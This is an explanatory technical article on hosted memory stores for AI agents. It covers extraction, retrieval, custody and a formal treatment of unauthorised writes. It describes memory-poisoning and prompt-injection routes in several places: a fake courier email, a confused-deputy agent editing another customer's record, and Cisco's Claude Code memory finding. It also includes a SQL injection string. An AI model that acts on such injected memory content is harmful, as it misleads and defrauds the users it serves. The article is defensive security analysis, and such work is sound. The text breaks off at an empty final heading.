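# Hosted storage for AI agent memory and its protection against unauthorised writes

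## What a hosted memory store is and how an agent uses it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, choosing at each one what to write, look up or do next. Agent memory is information kept outside the model for the agent to use in later sessions, such as a customer's delivery address or a fix that worked last time. The database, index or set of files that holds this information is the memory store. A hosted store is one that another company runs and the agent reaches over a network. It lets the operator, the person or company that builds or deploys the agent, add lasting memory without building the store. The risk is that anyone who can change the store can change what the agent later treats as true, without touching the model or the agent's code.

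### Why the memory sits outside the model

A program sends a language model some text, called the prompt, and gets text back. The model keeps nothing from the call afterwards. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same rule for Claude, so a program must send the whole history again with every new message to continue a conversation. Developers may insert earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and the model has no record to compare them with.

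Anthropic and OpenAI can both store a conversation for the developer. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI keeps ordinary responses for 30 days by default and sets no such limit on the contents of a conversation object. The model's maker runs these stores, but the model itself remains stateless. When a developer continues a chain of responses by citing the previous response's identifier, OpenAI still bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) as new input.

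The context window, the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, also limits how much an agent can send each time. A support agent with years of chats can't fit them all in the prompt, so something has to choose what to keep and, later, what to bring back.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study of attacks on agent memory, write the whole arrangement as M = (S, W, R):

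- S is the persistent store.
- W: C → S is the write function. It takes a context from C, roughly everything in front of the model at that moment, and produces an update to the store.
- R: Q → P(E) is the retrieval function. It takes a query from Q and returns some subset of the stored entries E. (P(E) is the set of all subsets of E.)

Strictly, W should also take the existing store as an input, since a sensible update depends on what is already there, but the notation is good enough to keep the parts separate. The same paper divides the contents of S into factual memory (Ana's address), experience memory (what the agent tried on a past ticket and how it went) and procedural memory (a reusable set of steps the agent loads and follows). A bad procedural entry probably does the most harm, because the agent executes it rather than just considering it.

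### One memory, from conversation to store

Suppose a shop's support agent keeps memories of two customers, Ana and Ben, in one hosted store. On 3 March Ana asks about a late parcel. She mentions that she is never home on weekdays and wants future parcels to go to the pickup point in Mill Street. After the agent answers and Ana closes the chat, the model itself keeps no record of the conversation.

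The shop's program now sends the chat to the store. With Mem0, which sells a memory service, this takes a single web request. Mem0's *Add Memories* lists the request's fields as a key that gives the shop access, the messages, an identifier such as `user_id` for the customer, and optional labels such as where the conversation took place. The service immediately replies that the job is pending and completes it in the background.

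In extraction, a language model turns the messages into short facts that make sense on their own, using earlier messages under the same identifier as context. In the example in Mem0's *Add Memory*, a user who has already introduced a dog called Biscuit later writes that "he" turned 5, and the stored fact includes the dog's name. An operator can switch extraction off, in which case the service stores the text word for word.

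So the model that chooses what the shop remembers about Ana may not be the one she talked to. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes the prompts for this step in its service, AgentCore Memory. According to AWS's *How it works*, the default prompt for factual memories tells the extracting model to take information only from the user's messages and to use the assistant's messages as supporting context. This rule is sensible, but it is an instruction to a language model, and no code enforces it once the messages are in the prompt.

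The next step is to reconcile new facts with those already in the store. Suppose Ana changes her pickup point in June. Mem0 only adds records, so both addresses stay. Zep, another memory service, marks the March address as no longer valid and keeps it alongside the new one. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* also describes keeping the older version, while searches return the newer one. AWS uses a second prompt for this step, which it calls consolidation. A model either adds a record, merges the new detail into an existing record, or does nothing, and the prompt tells it to add a new record when facts contradict each other. None of the four simply overwrites the old address, but they differ a good deal in how clearly they mark it as old.

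Ana's record might look like this. The layout follows what Mem0 returns from a search, minus a few fields:

```
{
  "id": "mem-0417",
  "user_id": "ana",
  "metadata": { "source": "support_chat" },
  "memory": "Ana wants parcels sent to the pickup point in Mill Street",
  "created_at": "2026-03-03T10:12:00Z"
}
```

A memory record lists an owner, a source, a text and a time, but no authority has certified them. The source is whatever label the shop's program attached, if it attached one. The time can be backdated through a parameter that Mem0 accepts. By default, Mem0 files a fact from the user's messages under the user and a fact from the assistant's messages under the agent, so a record made this way carries only one of those identifiers.

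### Finding it again

Three weeks later Ana asks, "Where will my new order go?" Her question shares no words with the stored text, so a keyword search would not find it. The usual solution is to search by embedding.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a piece of text. Supabase's *Semantic search* suggests picturing the numbers as the coordinates of a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. The system computes an embedding for each memory when storing it and for each question when it arrives, then returns the memories nearest to the question. Both embeddings must come from the same model, because distances between embeddings from different models don't measure similarity in meaning.

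A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more (Supabase's sample table uses 512), but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question is (0.9, 0.2), the Mill Street memory is (0.8, 0.3), and a memory of Ana's shoe size is (0.1, 0.9). The question's similarity is about 0.99 to the Mill Street memory and about 0.32 to the shoe size memory. Supabase's sample search returns at most ten results with a similarity above 0.78, so it would return only Mill Street. Mem0 combines this kind of search with matching on keywords and on the names of people and things, and merges the results into one score between 0 and 1, according to Mem0's *Search Memories*. It also returns ten results unless the caller asks for another number.

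Suppose the store also holds "Ben wants parcels left with the concierge". Its meaning is similar to that of Ana's memory, so its point lies close to hers, and similarity alone cannot separate the two customers' memories. The search also has to filter by owner. Mem0 rejects a search that names no user, agent, app or session. On a general database such as Supabase's, the operator writes the filter. If it runs only after the database has picked the ten nearest memories, Ana's search can return nothing, because those ten may all belong to other customers.

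### Back into the prompt

Retrieved text affects the model only if it is added to the next prompt, and services differ in whether they or the application add it. The AgentCore harness, Amazon's ready-made program for running an agent, does this automatically. AWS's *Memory* describes it as searching long-term memory on every call and adding the results to the context before the model starts reasoning. According to Zep's *Unified context*, Zep returns the selected context and lets the application decide how to place it in the request.

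A developer can easily store memories without ever passing them to the model. The sample code in Mem0's *Memory-Powered Support Agent* saves each customer's query and has a separate function for listing the memories, but it sends the model only a one-line system prompt and the new query. A shop that copied this code unchanged would fill a store that never affected the agent's answers. In the notation above, the code has S, W and R, but the output of R never reaches the model.

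When the agent retrieves the line about Mill Street, Ana's prompt contains that line, the shop's instructions and her question, all as text in one sequence. Dash and colleagues argue that this is dangerous because agents retrieve stored entries without verifying their origin, and models cannot reliably work out which part of a mixed context came from where. Their experiments covered two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and did not survey hosted services, some of which record more about an entry's origin than others. Zep, for instance, links each fact to the message or document it came from. This link helps only if a program or the model checks it before acting.

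### Three kinds of hosted store, and the alternatives

The most basic choice is a general hosted database. Supabase, for example, hosts Postgres, a widely used open-source database. It provides storage and a way to search by embedding, and the operator writes the extraction code, the search function and the code that fills the prompt. Supabase's sample table has columns for an identifier, the text and the embedding, but none for the owner, so an operator with more than one customer has to add one.

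A dedicated memory service such as Mem0 or Zep also takes over most of W and R. The operator sends in conversations and gets facts back. Zep stores these facts in a separate graph for each user, with people and things as the nodes and dated facts as the links between them.

Other stores come built into the platform that runs the agent. If someone creates an AgentCore harness through the service's interface and leaves out the memory settings, AWS sets up managed memory by default, at the usual charges. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store on Claude Managed Agents, the company's platform for running agents, as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent reads and edits the files with its ordinary file tools, without a separate extraction model. A session can have up to eight stores, each with read-and-write access by default or read-only if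 the operator prefers. The shop could give Ana and Ben a store each, an arrangement Anthropic suggests, but in the running example they share one.

An agent can keep memory without another company hosting it. Coding agents often use local files. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, gives Claude Code as an example. People write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, and Claude adds its own notes about patterns and corrections. Anyone with access to the machine can open these files and fix them. With a self-hosted store, the operator goes beyond files and runs proper memory-store software on machines it controls. Mem0 publishes an open-source version for this purpose, and its support-agent sample keeps the memories in a database on the same computer as the program.

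Whether a memory store is hosted or self-hosted depends on who runs the store, regardless of where the agent runs. That same sample has a self-hosted store, even though it sends every customer query to OpenAI, where the model runs. An operator can also run a Claude agent's workspace on its own machines while Anthropic hosts the store. A helper program then downloads a copy of the memories and keeps it in sync.

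### Who may write: the basic terms

A principal is a user, agent or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. In the example, Ana and Ben are principals, and so are the support agent, the shop's server and the employee who logs in to the memory service's dashboard. Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorisation means checking whether that principal may do what it asks. A system can correctly identify Ben and still wrongly let him edit Ana's address.

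AgentCore Memory stores records in namespaces, which are labelled partitions of the store with names like file paths. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* includes a sample policy that permits retrieval only from one agent's partition. The policy covers only reading, so an operator who wants to control writes has to set that out separately.

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs. Most programs authenticate to a hosted store with an API key, a string they send with each request. According to Supabase's *API keys*, the key identifies an application rather than a person, and a separate login system identifies the user. Supabase issues two main types of key. A publishable key can appear in a public web page because it gives access only to what row-level security allows. Row-level security is a set of database rules that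 determine who may read or change each row. A secret key bypasses all of these rules, so it belongs only on servers the operator controls.

With Mem0, the key belongs to the shop's workspace, and the customer's name is a field in the request. Nothing in the documented request authenticates Ana herself, so the shop has to do that through its own login. Its program then has to copy the right identifier into `user_id`. If the program copies Ben's by mistake, or a stranger gets the key and enters Ana's, Mem0 still receives a well-formed request.

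## Why agents keep memory on other companies' servers, and who answers for its security

The shop in the running example could run its own memory store and keep Ana's address off other companies' machines, but it would then have to keep a server running, back it up, and install or write the software that turns chats into memories. A hosted store removes most of that work, but the operator loses some control over who holds the data, how long they keep it and whether the service will exist next year. The operator also takes on the easily missed duty of keeping harmful content out of memory, which AWS and Zep both tell customers is the customer's job.

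### What a hosted store does for the operator

Many agents work in a sandbox, an isolated temporary computer where they can run commands without damaging anything else. On Claude Managed Agents, the state an agent builds up is lost when the session ends, according to Anthropic, so notes on the sandbox's own disk would be lost too. The platform copies the agent's changes to a hosted store, which outlasts the sandbox, so the agent can use them in the next session.

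This is a good reason to keep memory outside the sandbox, but another company doesn't have to keep it. The shop could connect the sandbox to its own database. The hosted store's main advantage is that it is already available, and an operator can attach one with a few lines in the request that starts the session.

Hosted storage also lets people use the same agent on several devices. Letta Code is a coding agent with lasting memory. According to its maker, Letta, agents stay on the user's disk and may need manual backups if the user has no account, but signing in backs them up to Letta Cloud and makes them available on other devices. A laptop at home can't easily make its agents available to a phone, since the laptop may be asleep or unreachable from outside.

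Several agents may also need the same memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside per-user stores that they can also change. Sharing causes trouble when two agents edit the same entry at the same time. Suppose one agent adds Ana's new phone number to her file while another corrects her pickup point. If both read the old file and then save a full copy, the second save erases the first agent's change. To avoid this, a program can send Anthropic's store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the version it read. If the stored text has changed since then, the hashes differ, and the store rejects the update until the program has read the file again. This check prevents accidental overwrites, but it doesn't stop an attacker with write access, who can also read the latest version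 first.

Hosting also saves companies the work of running extraction, search and backups as their number of customers grows. In Anthropic's announcement, the messaging company Ando says memory lets it "stop building memory infra and focus on the product itself". Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors. That figure comes from a testimonial in a product launch, with no description of the comparison behind it. It also concerns the value of memory rather than of hosting, so a self-hosted store might have done as well.

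Agents now set up hosted databases themselves. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026), an article on the news site SiliconANGLE, reports that agents create about 60% of new databases on Supabase. The figure covers databases for any purpose, so it doesn't measure how much agent memory Supabase holds. It also counts databases that agents quickly abandon the same as ones that companies rely on, and Harold Giménez, Supabase's vice-president of product and technology, says agents do launch disposable workloads and abandon them. The figure still matters for security, because a database that an agent created may have settings that nobody has checked.

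### What the operator gives up

An operator with its own store decides which disk holds the data, who can log in and when to delete it. With a hosted store, the provider sets much of this in its terms. Anthropic, for example, lists its terms by feature and offers two special arrangements. Under zero data retention, it doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Under HIPAA readiness, named after the American health-privacy law, a customer can sign a contract and process patients' information. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Managed Agents and all their sub-features, including memory stores, qualify for neither, except that self-hosted Managed Agents qualify for zero retention. Anthropic's separate memory tool, which leaves storage to the operator's own program, qualifies for both. A clinic that wants a Claude agent to remember its patients would therefore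 have to run the storage itself.

Customers who run their own memory store still send some of its text to Anthropic, because retrieved memories go to the model in the prompt. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models, and customers need its express authorisation to use them under zero retention. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever the retention arrangement.

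A host may keep old versions of a memory for longer or shorter than the operator needs. Suppose Ana asks the shop to erase her address. The store on Managed Agents keeps a version of every change, and these versions remain after the shop deletes the memory. The shop has to blank them out separately, wait for them to expire or delete the whole store. But versions may disappear after 30 days, so a shop that discovers tampering in the third month may no longer have the history it needs unless it exported a copy.

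A provider can also close the service. OpenAI's Assistants API, an early toolkit for building agents, kept each conversation on OpenAI's servers as a "thread" that an assistant could resume later. One developer, replying to OpenAI's *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025), recalled that the launch message had invited developers to "hand off thread state management to OpenAI". OpenAI gave a year's notice in that post and shut the service down on 26 August 2026. Before the shutdown, its *Assistants migration guide* included sample code for copying old threads to the replacement service, but OpenAI declined to provide an automated tool. The call that retrieved a thread's messages no longer works, according to the current version of the guide, so developers now depend on any copies their own applications kept.

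The day after OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, a developer started a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026). Their company's help bot had stopped working. Someone who had since left had typed its instructions into OpenAI's dashboard years earlier, and no other copy existed. The documents the bot searched were still readable, but every request for the assistant returned a "not found" error. Another developer had known about the shutdown but hadn't realised that their own product used the API. They found the missing text in logs at a separate monitoring company. A third complained that OpenAI had emailed them about the end of the API without mentioning that it would delete their content. OpenAI had given a year's notice, which is fairly generous, but it didn't reach everyone who needed it. These developers lost instructions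 rather than customers' memories, but the shutdown cut off stored conversation threads in the same way.

Providers also change their products while staying in business. Letta announced in *Our next phase* (2026) that it was retiring the server-side tools agents used to edit memory in its database, and moving to files under version control. It removed some older features immediately and planned to remove larger ones by mid-April, so customers had to rewrite their code to meet Letta's deadlines.

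Outages are shorter, but they come without notice. Supermemory's *Incident report* (2026) describes nearly five hours on 6 March when this hosted memory service slowed badly and some requests timed out. Supermemory updated a usage counter in its Postgres database on every request with an API key. Postgres writes a new copy of a row at each update and clears the old one later, and under heavy load the old copies piled up faster than it could clear them. Eventually even the queries that checked API keys timed out. Supermemory lost no data, but neither its alerts nor its status page showed a problem. An operator needs a rule for what its agent may do during an outage. The shop's agent can safely discuss opening times without its memories of Ana, but it shouldn't guess where to send her parcel.

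ChatGPT users' saved memories went missing on 6 November 2025, the date given in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI restored some of them, warned that people who had created memories during the incident might still see gaps, and later reported a full recovery. A hosted store can also depend on another hosted service. On 29 January 2026, an outage at the company that supplied Zep's search disrupted Zep's retrieval, according to Pingoru's *Zep Software incident* (2026).

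Self-hosting isn't necessarily safer. A small shop's server would probably fail more often than Supermemory's, and self-hosted memory software has also had serious access flaws. The operator can easily reduce the risk to continuity by regularly exporting the store to somewhere it controls. A copy wouldn't have kept the help bot running, but it would have saved the instructions. Loss of custody is harder to fix, because the provider still holds the original after the operator makes a copy. For patients' records, or anything the operator has promised to erase on request, the provider's terms may determine whether hosted storage is an option, however convenient it is.

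### Keeping sensitive details on the user's device

An operator can keep more custody by removing sensitive details before the upload. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, do this with a small language model on the user's phone or computer:

1. The model finds sensitive pieces of text and gives each a type and a privacy level.
2. The device replaces each piece with a typed placeholder, such as EMAIL_1, and saves the real value in a local database.
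3. The hosted service extracts, stores and retrieves memories that contain only the placeholders.
4. When a reply comes back, the device puts the real values in again.

If Ana writes "Send it to 14 Mill Street", the store might receive "Send it to ADDRESS_1". There are four privacy levels. The lowest covers general tastes and habits, which need no replacement. The second covers details that identify a person, the third covers information that could cause serious harm if it leaked, such as medical records, and the highest covers anything a thief could use immediately, such as a password. The user chooses the level at which replacement starts.

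Chen and colleagues state the aim as an optimisation problem. The system should choose its replacing and restoring functions to minimise

R_priv = Pr(an attacker recovers at least one sensitive item from what the cloud holds)

subject to

L_util = U(Y_ideal) − U(Ŷ) ≤ ε

where Y_ideal is the answer the agent would give with the full text, Ŷ is the answer after replacement and restoration, U measures usefulness, and ε is the loss the user will accept.

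There is good evidence that memory stays useful with this protection. In experiments on three memory systems and two datasets, replacing all three sensitive levels lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. On the team's own question set, Mem0 answered 68.62% of questions correctly with no protection and 67.89% with full replacement. Accuracy was 63.90% when the same text was replaced with numbered blanks without a type, and 26.75% when it was replaced with asterisks. The type matters because a model can still work out where Ana's parcels go if the blank is labelled as an address.

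The evidence on privacy is more indirect. Chen and colleagues estimated R_priv by measuring how well the model on the device finds sensitive text, not by attacking a cloud store. The best version had a recall score of 87.15% on synthetic conversations of the kind it had trained on, and 95.11% on another dataset with far fewer sensitive items. The scoring gives partial credit, so these figures don't directly give the number of missed secrets. The device uploads any sensitive text that the model misses as plain text.

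MemPrivacy also weakens part of the case for hosting. The real values sit on one device, so a second phone would need its own copy. The shop needs the real address to send anything, so it would have to get it another way. Placeholders also don't protect the store from tampering. Someone who could edit Ana's record could change ADDRESS_1 to ADDRESS_2, and her phone would fill in the wrong address.

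### Whose job is it to keep harmful memories out?

Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* defines memory poisoning as placing false or harmful content in memory so that it affects later sessions, possibly days or weeks after the write. One route is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text and wrongly treats it as an instruction. According to AWS's *Encrypt your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory*, AWS is responsible for the hardware, software, networking and buildings, while the customer is responsible for preventing prompt injection and memory poisoning. AWS suggests running its Guardrails filter on text going into and out of memory, and testing the application with simulated attacks. It encrypts the store even if the customer supplies no key, but encryption limits who can read the stored data and does not check whether a memory is true.

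AWS argues by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query many databases. Suppose the shop's program builds a query by pasting in whatever name a visitor types:

```
SELECT text FROM memories WHERE owner = 'ana'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name produces this:

```
SELECT text FROM memories WHERE owner = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The second condition is always true, so the database returns every customer's memories. The database ran the query correctly, and the mistake is in the shop's code. AWS argues that customers who rent its databases have always had to prevent this themselves, and that prompt injection is the same sort of problem.

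Zep's *Memory security best practices* likewise says, "Your application owns the security boundary around Zep". Zep authenticates requests and separates data by project, user and graph. The application is responsible for taking the user's identifier from a real login, checking content before sending it, keeping retrieved memories out of the system message (the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions), and deciding whether an action may go ahead. This division makes sense because if Ben persuades the agent to save "Ana approves refunds to this account", Zep cannot detect that it is false, but the shop can check with Ana before it pays.

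The SQL analogy has a weakness, because SQL injection has a proper fix. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads that text as part of the command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from everything before it, with no built-in line between instructions and data. The article concludes that it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection. Stored text also has more power in an agent than in an ordinary database. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls this "executable influence". For example, a note about always using the production database is only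 text until an agent acts on it.

So AWS assigns its customers a job that they can't finish. This doesn't make it AWS's job, because AWS can't finish it either. David C recommends ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and the operator is usually the one who chooses the agent's tools. But if both sides can only reduce the risk, it makes sense to ask who runs each step. With default settings, the answer depends on the product:

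| Step | Supabase | Zep | AgentCore with Amazon's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning conversations into memories | Operator | Zep | AWS |
| Finding memories for a question | Operator | Zep | AWS |
| Putting them in the prompt | Operator | Operator | AWS |
| Deciding whether an action may go ahead | Operator | Operator | Operator |

The database analogy fits the Supabase column well but AgentCore less well, because a rented database stores what the customer's program sends, while AgentCore uses a model to select what to keep. Suppose Ana pastes into the chat an email from a fake courier containing a request to send all future parcels to a different depot. The model may well save the depot as Ana's preference despite AWS's rule about using only the user's messages, because the pasted email is part of her message. The shop can filter her message before sending it to AgentCore and filter the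 memory after retrieving it, but the model selects what to save between those checks, inside AWS's service.

AWS publishes its default extraction prompts, and Mem0 lets operators switch extraction off, so it would be too strong to accuse providers of hiding it. Still, an operator who accepts the defaults relies on the provider's judgements, and the history of SQL injection suggests that defaults matter a great deal. By David C's account, the attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches then led to better defaults and approaches, so that SQL injection is now rare on websites. Much of that improvement must have come from the toolmakers, since they set the defaults. AWS appeals to this history, but it is also a reason to ask more of providers.

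Zep's own service lets operators exclude text by source, but only if they go beyond the default setup. For example, a shop might want to label text from an outside email and exclude it when the agent is about to issue a refund. Labels on ordinary chat messages don't carry over to the facts that Zep derives from them, so the shop has to add the text through a different call. The standard request for a user's context doesn't accept a source filter either, though it does apply any access policy attached to the API key.

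A reasonable division of responsibility would follow the table. The provider would answer for extraction, retrieval and anything its own software puts in the prompt, and the operator would answer for identifying users and authorising actions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its list for AI agents as entry ASI06. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry calls for memory to receive the same scrutiny as credentials, but doesn't divide the work between provider and customer.

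The same post describes a provider changing a default. Researchers at Cisco found that a developer who downloaded a code project and let Claude Code install the packages it needed could end up with an attacker's text in the agent's persistent memory. Claude Code included that memory in its system prompt, so the text could influence later sessions and unrelated projects. After Cisco reported this, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The attack started on the developer's own machine rather than in a hosted store, but Anthropic's change closed that path for everyone who updated. Zep gives its customers similar advice about system messages, but the advice protects only those who follow it.

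Operators who don't want to wait for their provider can use Agent Memory Guard, an open-source program from OWASP. It screens every memory read and write and came out on 1 June 2026, according to *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*, a newsletter from the security vendor Kiteworks. The operator's rules determine whether the program allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks a suspicious entry. If the shop ran it in front of AgentCore, the program could inspect Ana's message before the upload and the resulting memory at retrieval, but it could not screen the extraction itself.

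## What counts as an unauthorised write

Suppose the shop's memory store records that Ana wants her parcels sent to a depot in Dock Road. Ana may have asked for this, Ben may have edited her record, or the agent may have copied the instruction from a fake courier's email. The stored sentence is the same in all three cases, so you can't tell from its wording whether the write was authorised.

A store has write integrity if only principals with permission have created or changed its memories, and nobody has altered them since. An unauthorised write is a change that breaks this property.

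A store can fail in other ways without losing write integrity. If a stranger reads Ana's address without changing it, the store has lost confidentiality. Supermemory's outage was a loss of availability, since customers couldn't reach memories that were still intact.

Whether a write is authorised is also separate from whether its content is true. If Ana mistypes her house number, the write is authorised but the stored address is wrong. If Ben changes her record without permission, the write is unauthorised even if he happens to enter her real new address. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) makes the same distinction. It defines data integrity in terms of unauthorised or accidental change, destruction and loss, and has separate terms for whether the information is correct and whether its source is trustworthy.

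### The Write Authorization condition

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, turn this idea into a condition that an auditor can test. They call it Write Authorization:

WA(M_t): for every m ∈ M_t, src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

- M_t is everything in memory at time t, including any summaries, search indexes, snapshots and copies that the audit covers.
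- m is one entry, such as Ana's pickup point.
- src(m) is the principal that the entry came from, and ⊥ means that there is no such principal.
- t_w(m) is the time of the write.
- auth_W is the permission check. It equals 1 if the system authenticated the source, tied it to this particular write, and had a policy at that time which allowed the write.

A field in the record that reads "approved" doesn't satisfy auth_W, because the system itself has to evaluate the policy. The `user_id` in Ana's record also doesn't prove that she is the source, because the shop's program fills it in.

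The time of a write matters because permissions change. Suppose Ana lets Ben manage her deliveries until the end of May. An edit he makes in April remains authorised after that date. An edit he makes in June is unauthorised, and remains so even if Ana gives him permission again in July.

The condition is only as strict as the policy. If the shop let every customer edit every record, Ben could rewrite Ana's address and still meet the condition. Lin and colleagues accept this and say that whether a policy is adequate depends on which attacks the operator has in mind.

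### Four routes to a wrong address

The simplest unauthorised write happens when nobody checks who is writing. If Ben sends a request with `user_id` set to "ana", the store accepts it, as some real memory software would have. The record names Ana, but nobody authenticated her, so src(m) = ⊥ and the write does not meet the condition.

A shop may instead check identity but not permission. Ben logs in as himself, then submits a write with Ana's record number in place of his own. The system correctly identifies Ben as the source, but auth_W equals 0 under any sensible policy, so the condition excludes this write too.

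Instead of accessing the store himself, Ben can also email the shop, "Ana has moved. Please send her parcels to Dock Road." The agent reads the email and updates Ana's record. It has permission to do so and passes every check. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Whether the condition excludes its write depends on who counts as the source.

Finally, Ana may give the wrong depot in good faith. She is the authenticated source and may change her own address, so the condition allows the write. Purdue's *Integrity*, a lecture on a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson, describes a stricter commercial rule under which even authorised users must not be able to corrupt records. The shop could follow it by checking each new address against a list of real depots. This would catch some of Ana's mistakes, but it checks the content of the address, and knowing who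 wrote it doesn't help with that.

### The confused deputy

The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in a file in its own directory. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

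Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy writes that "the compiler runs with authority stemming from two sources". It should have used its own authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to use for each write. Hardy also finds problems with the obvious patches. Refusing the name of the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and refusing the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there.

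Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them.

The shop could apply this idea by having its program give the agent access only to Ben's memories while it handles Ben's email. No wording in the email could then change Ana's record. The idea helps less when Ana pastes an email from a fake courier into her own chat, because the agent needs access to her record for that conversation. The model also receives her words and the courier's in the same prompt, whereas Hardy's compiler received its two file names by separate routes.

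### Who counts as the source

The write passes if the source of the Dock Road entry is the agent and fails if the source is Ben. Lin and colleagues clearly want it to fail, since they say the condition should keep untrusted outside content from entering memory as if the user had endorsed it. But their formula doesn't include a way to work out src(m), so an auditor who treats the last program to touch the entry as its source would approve the write.

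*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) offers a finer set of principals. It allows a principal to be a communication channel, or a compound that expresses a role or delegated authority. The shop could then give different permissions to "the agent acting for Ana" and "the agent acting for Ben". This deals with Ben's email but not with the one Ana pasted, because the agent is acting for her when it reads the courier's text.

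*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system that labels each write by the channel it arrived on: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The label never depends on the text's description of itself. A note that the agent derives from untrusted outside text is also labelled untrusted, even if the agent has rewritten every word. Otherwise an attacker could get a web page's content into trusted memory just by having the agent summarise it.

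Louck's guarantees depend on correct labels from the start. For the pasted email, the shop's program would have to mark the courier's text as outside material before the model saw it. If the program treated the whole message as Ana's, the rule would give the wrong answer.

Louck lets the system store outside text, but that text can't by itself justify an action such as a payment. Allowing storage seems right, because a courier's email may well contain a genuine delay notice. In the shop's case, the policy could allow "An email from Ben gives Dock Road as Ana's new address" and refuse "Ana wants parcels sent to Dock Road". The first accurately records an outsider's claim, while the second attributes that claim to Ana, and only she should be able to authorise that entry.

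### Hard cases

Suppose Ana tells the agent that she is an administrator, and it saves this as a fact. Ana is an authenticated source with permission to record things about herself, but the write can still be unauthorised, because auth_W takes the entry m as an input and the policy can therefore depend on the entry's content. For example, the policy can let Ana set her pickup point but not her own permissions. Enforcing this on free text is difficult, because a program has to recognise every way of claiming a role. A safer design takes roles from the login system and ignores any roles stored in memory.

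Suppose Ana writes, "I might move to Leeds in the autumn", and the provider's summariser stores "Ana is moving to Leeds". Lin and colleagues count such a change as an integrity problem even when the summariser is authorised. They cite an experiment called PASB, in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. Write Authorization allows the Leeds entry if the record names the summariser as its source. If the record names Ana as the source, it attributes to her a statement she never made. An accurate record would name the summariser and refer to Ana's message.

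Another agent may supply the memory. For example, the shop's returns agent might tell the support agent that Ana wants refunds on a new card. Authenticating the returns agent establishes who sent the note, but not whether the card number came from Ana or from a stranger's email. Receiving the note also doesn't automatically give the support agent permission to use it. Lin and colleagues make this point about skills, which are reusable procedures that agents learn. A skill's history can explain why one agent learned it, but the receiving system must decide whether another agent may use it. The same should hold for the card number, so the support agent's store needs its own check.

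The formula does not detect unauthorised deletion. Suppose Ana moves and asks the shop to stop using Mill Street, and Ben then deletes the record of that request. The old address is now the only one left, and the agent sends her next parcel there. Every remaining entry has a permitted source, so WA(M_t) holds. It would hold even if Ben deleted everything, because an empty store has no entries to fail the test. Yet the glossary counts destruction as a breach of data integrity, and so do several of the more than twenty definitions that NIST, the American standards agency, lists under *integrity*.

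One repair is to test events instead of surviving entries. Let H_t be the history of every creation, change and deletion up to time t:

for every e ∈ H_t, src(e) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(e), e, t(e)) = 1

Ben's deletion now fails, while a deletion that Ana requested passes. This check requires the shop to have a complete history that Ben can't edit. A language model can also start a deletion. In the 2025 version of Mem0 that Lin and colleagues examined, a model chose whether to add, update or delete a memory, so the policy has to cover the model's choices too.

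Even the repaired version applies to only one event at a time. Lin and colleagues report in *MemForm* (2026), a test of how agents form memories, that an agent's later behaviour can depend on which experiences it keeps, or the order in which it merges them, even if each experience is valid. Somebody who controls the selection could mislead an agent without adding any false entries.

### What the attacker can reach

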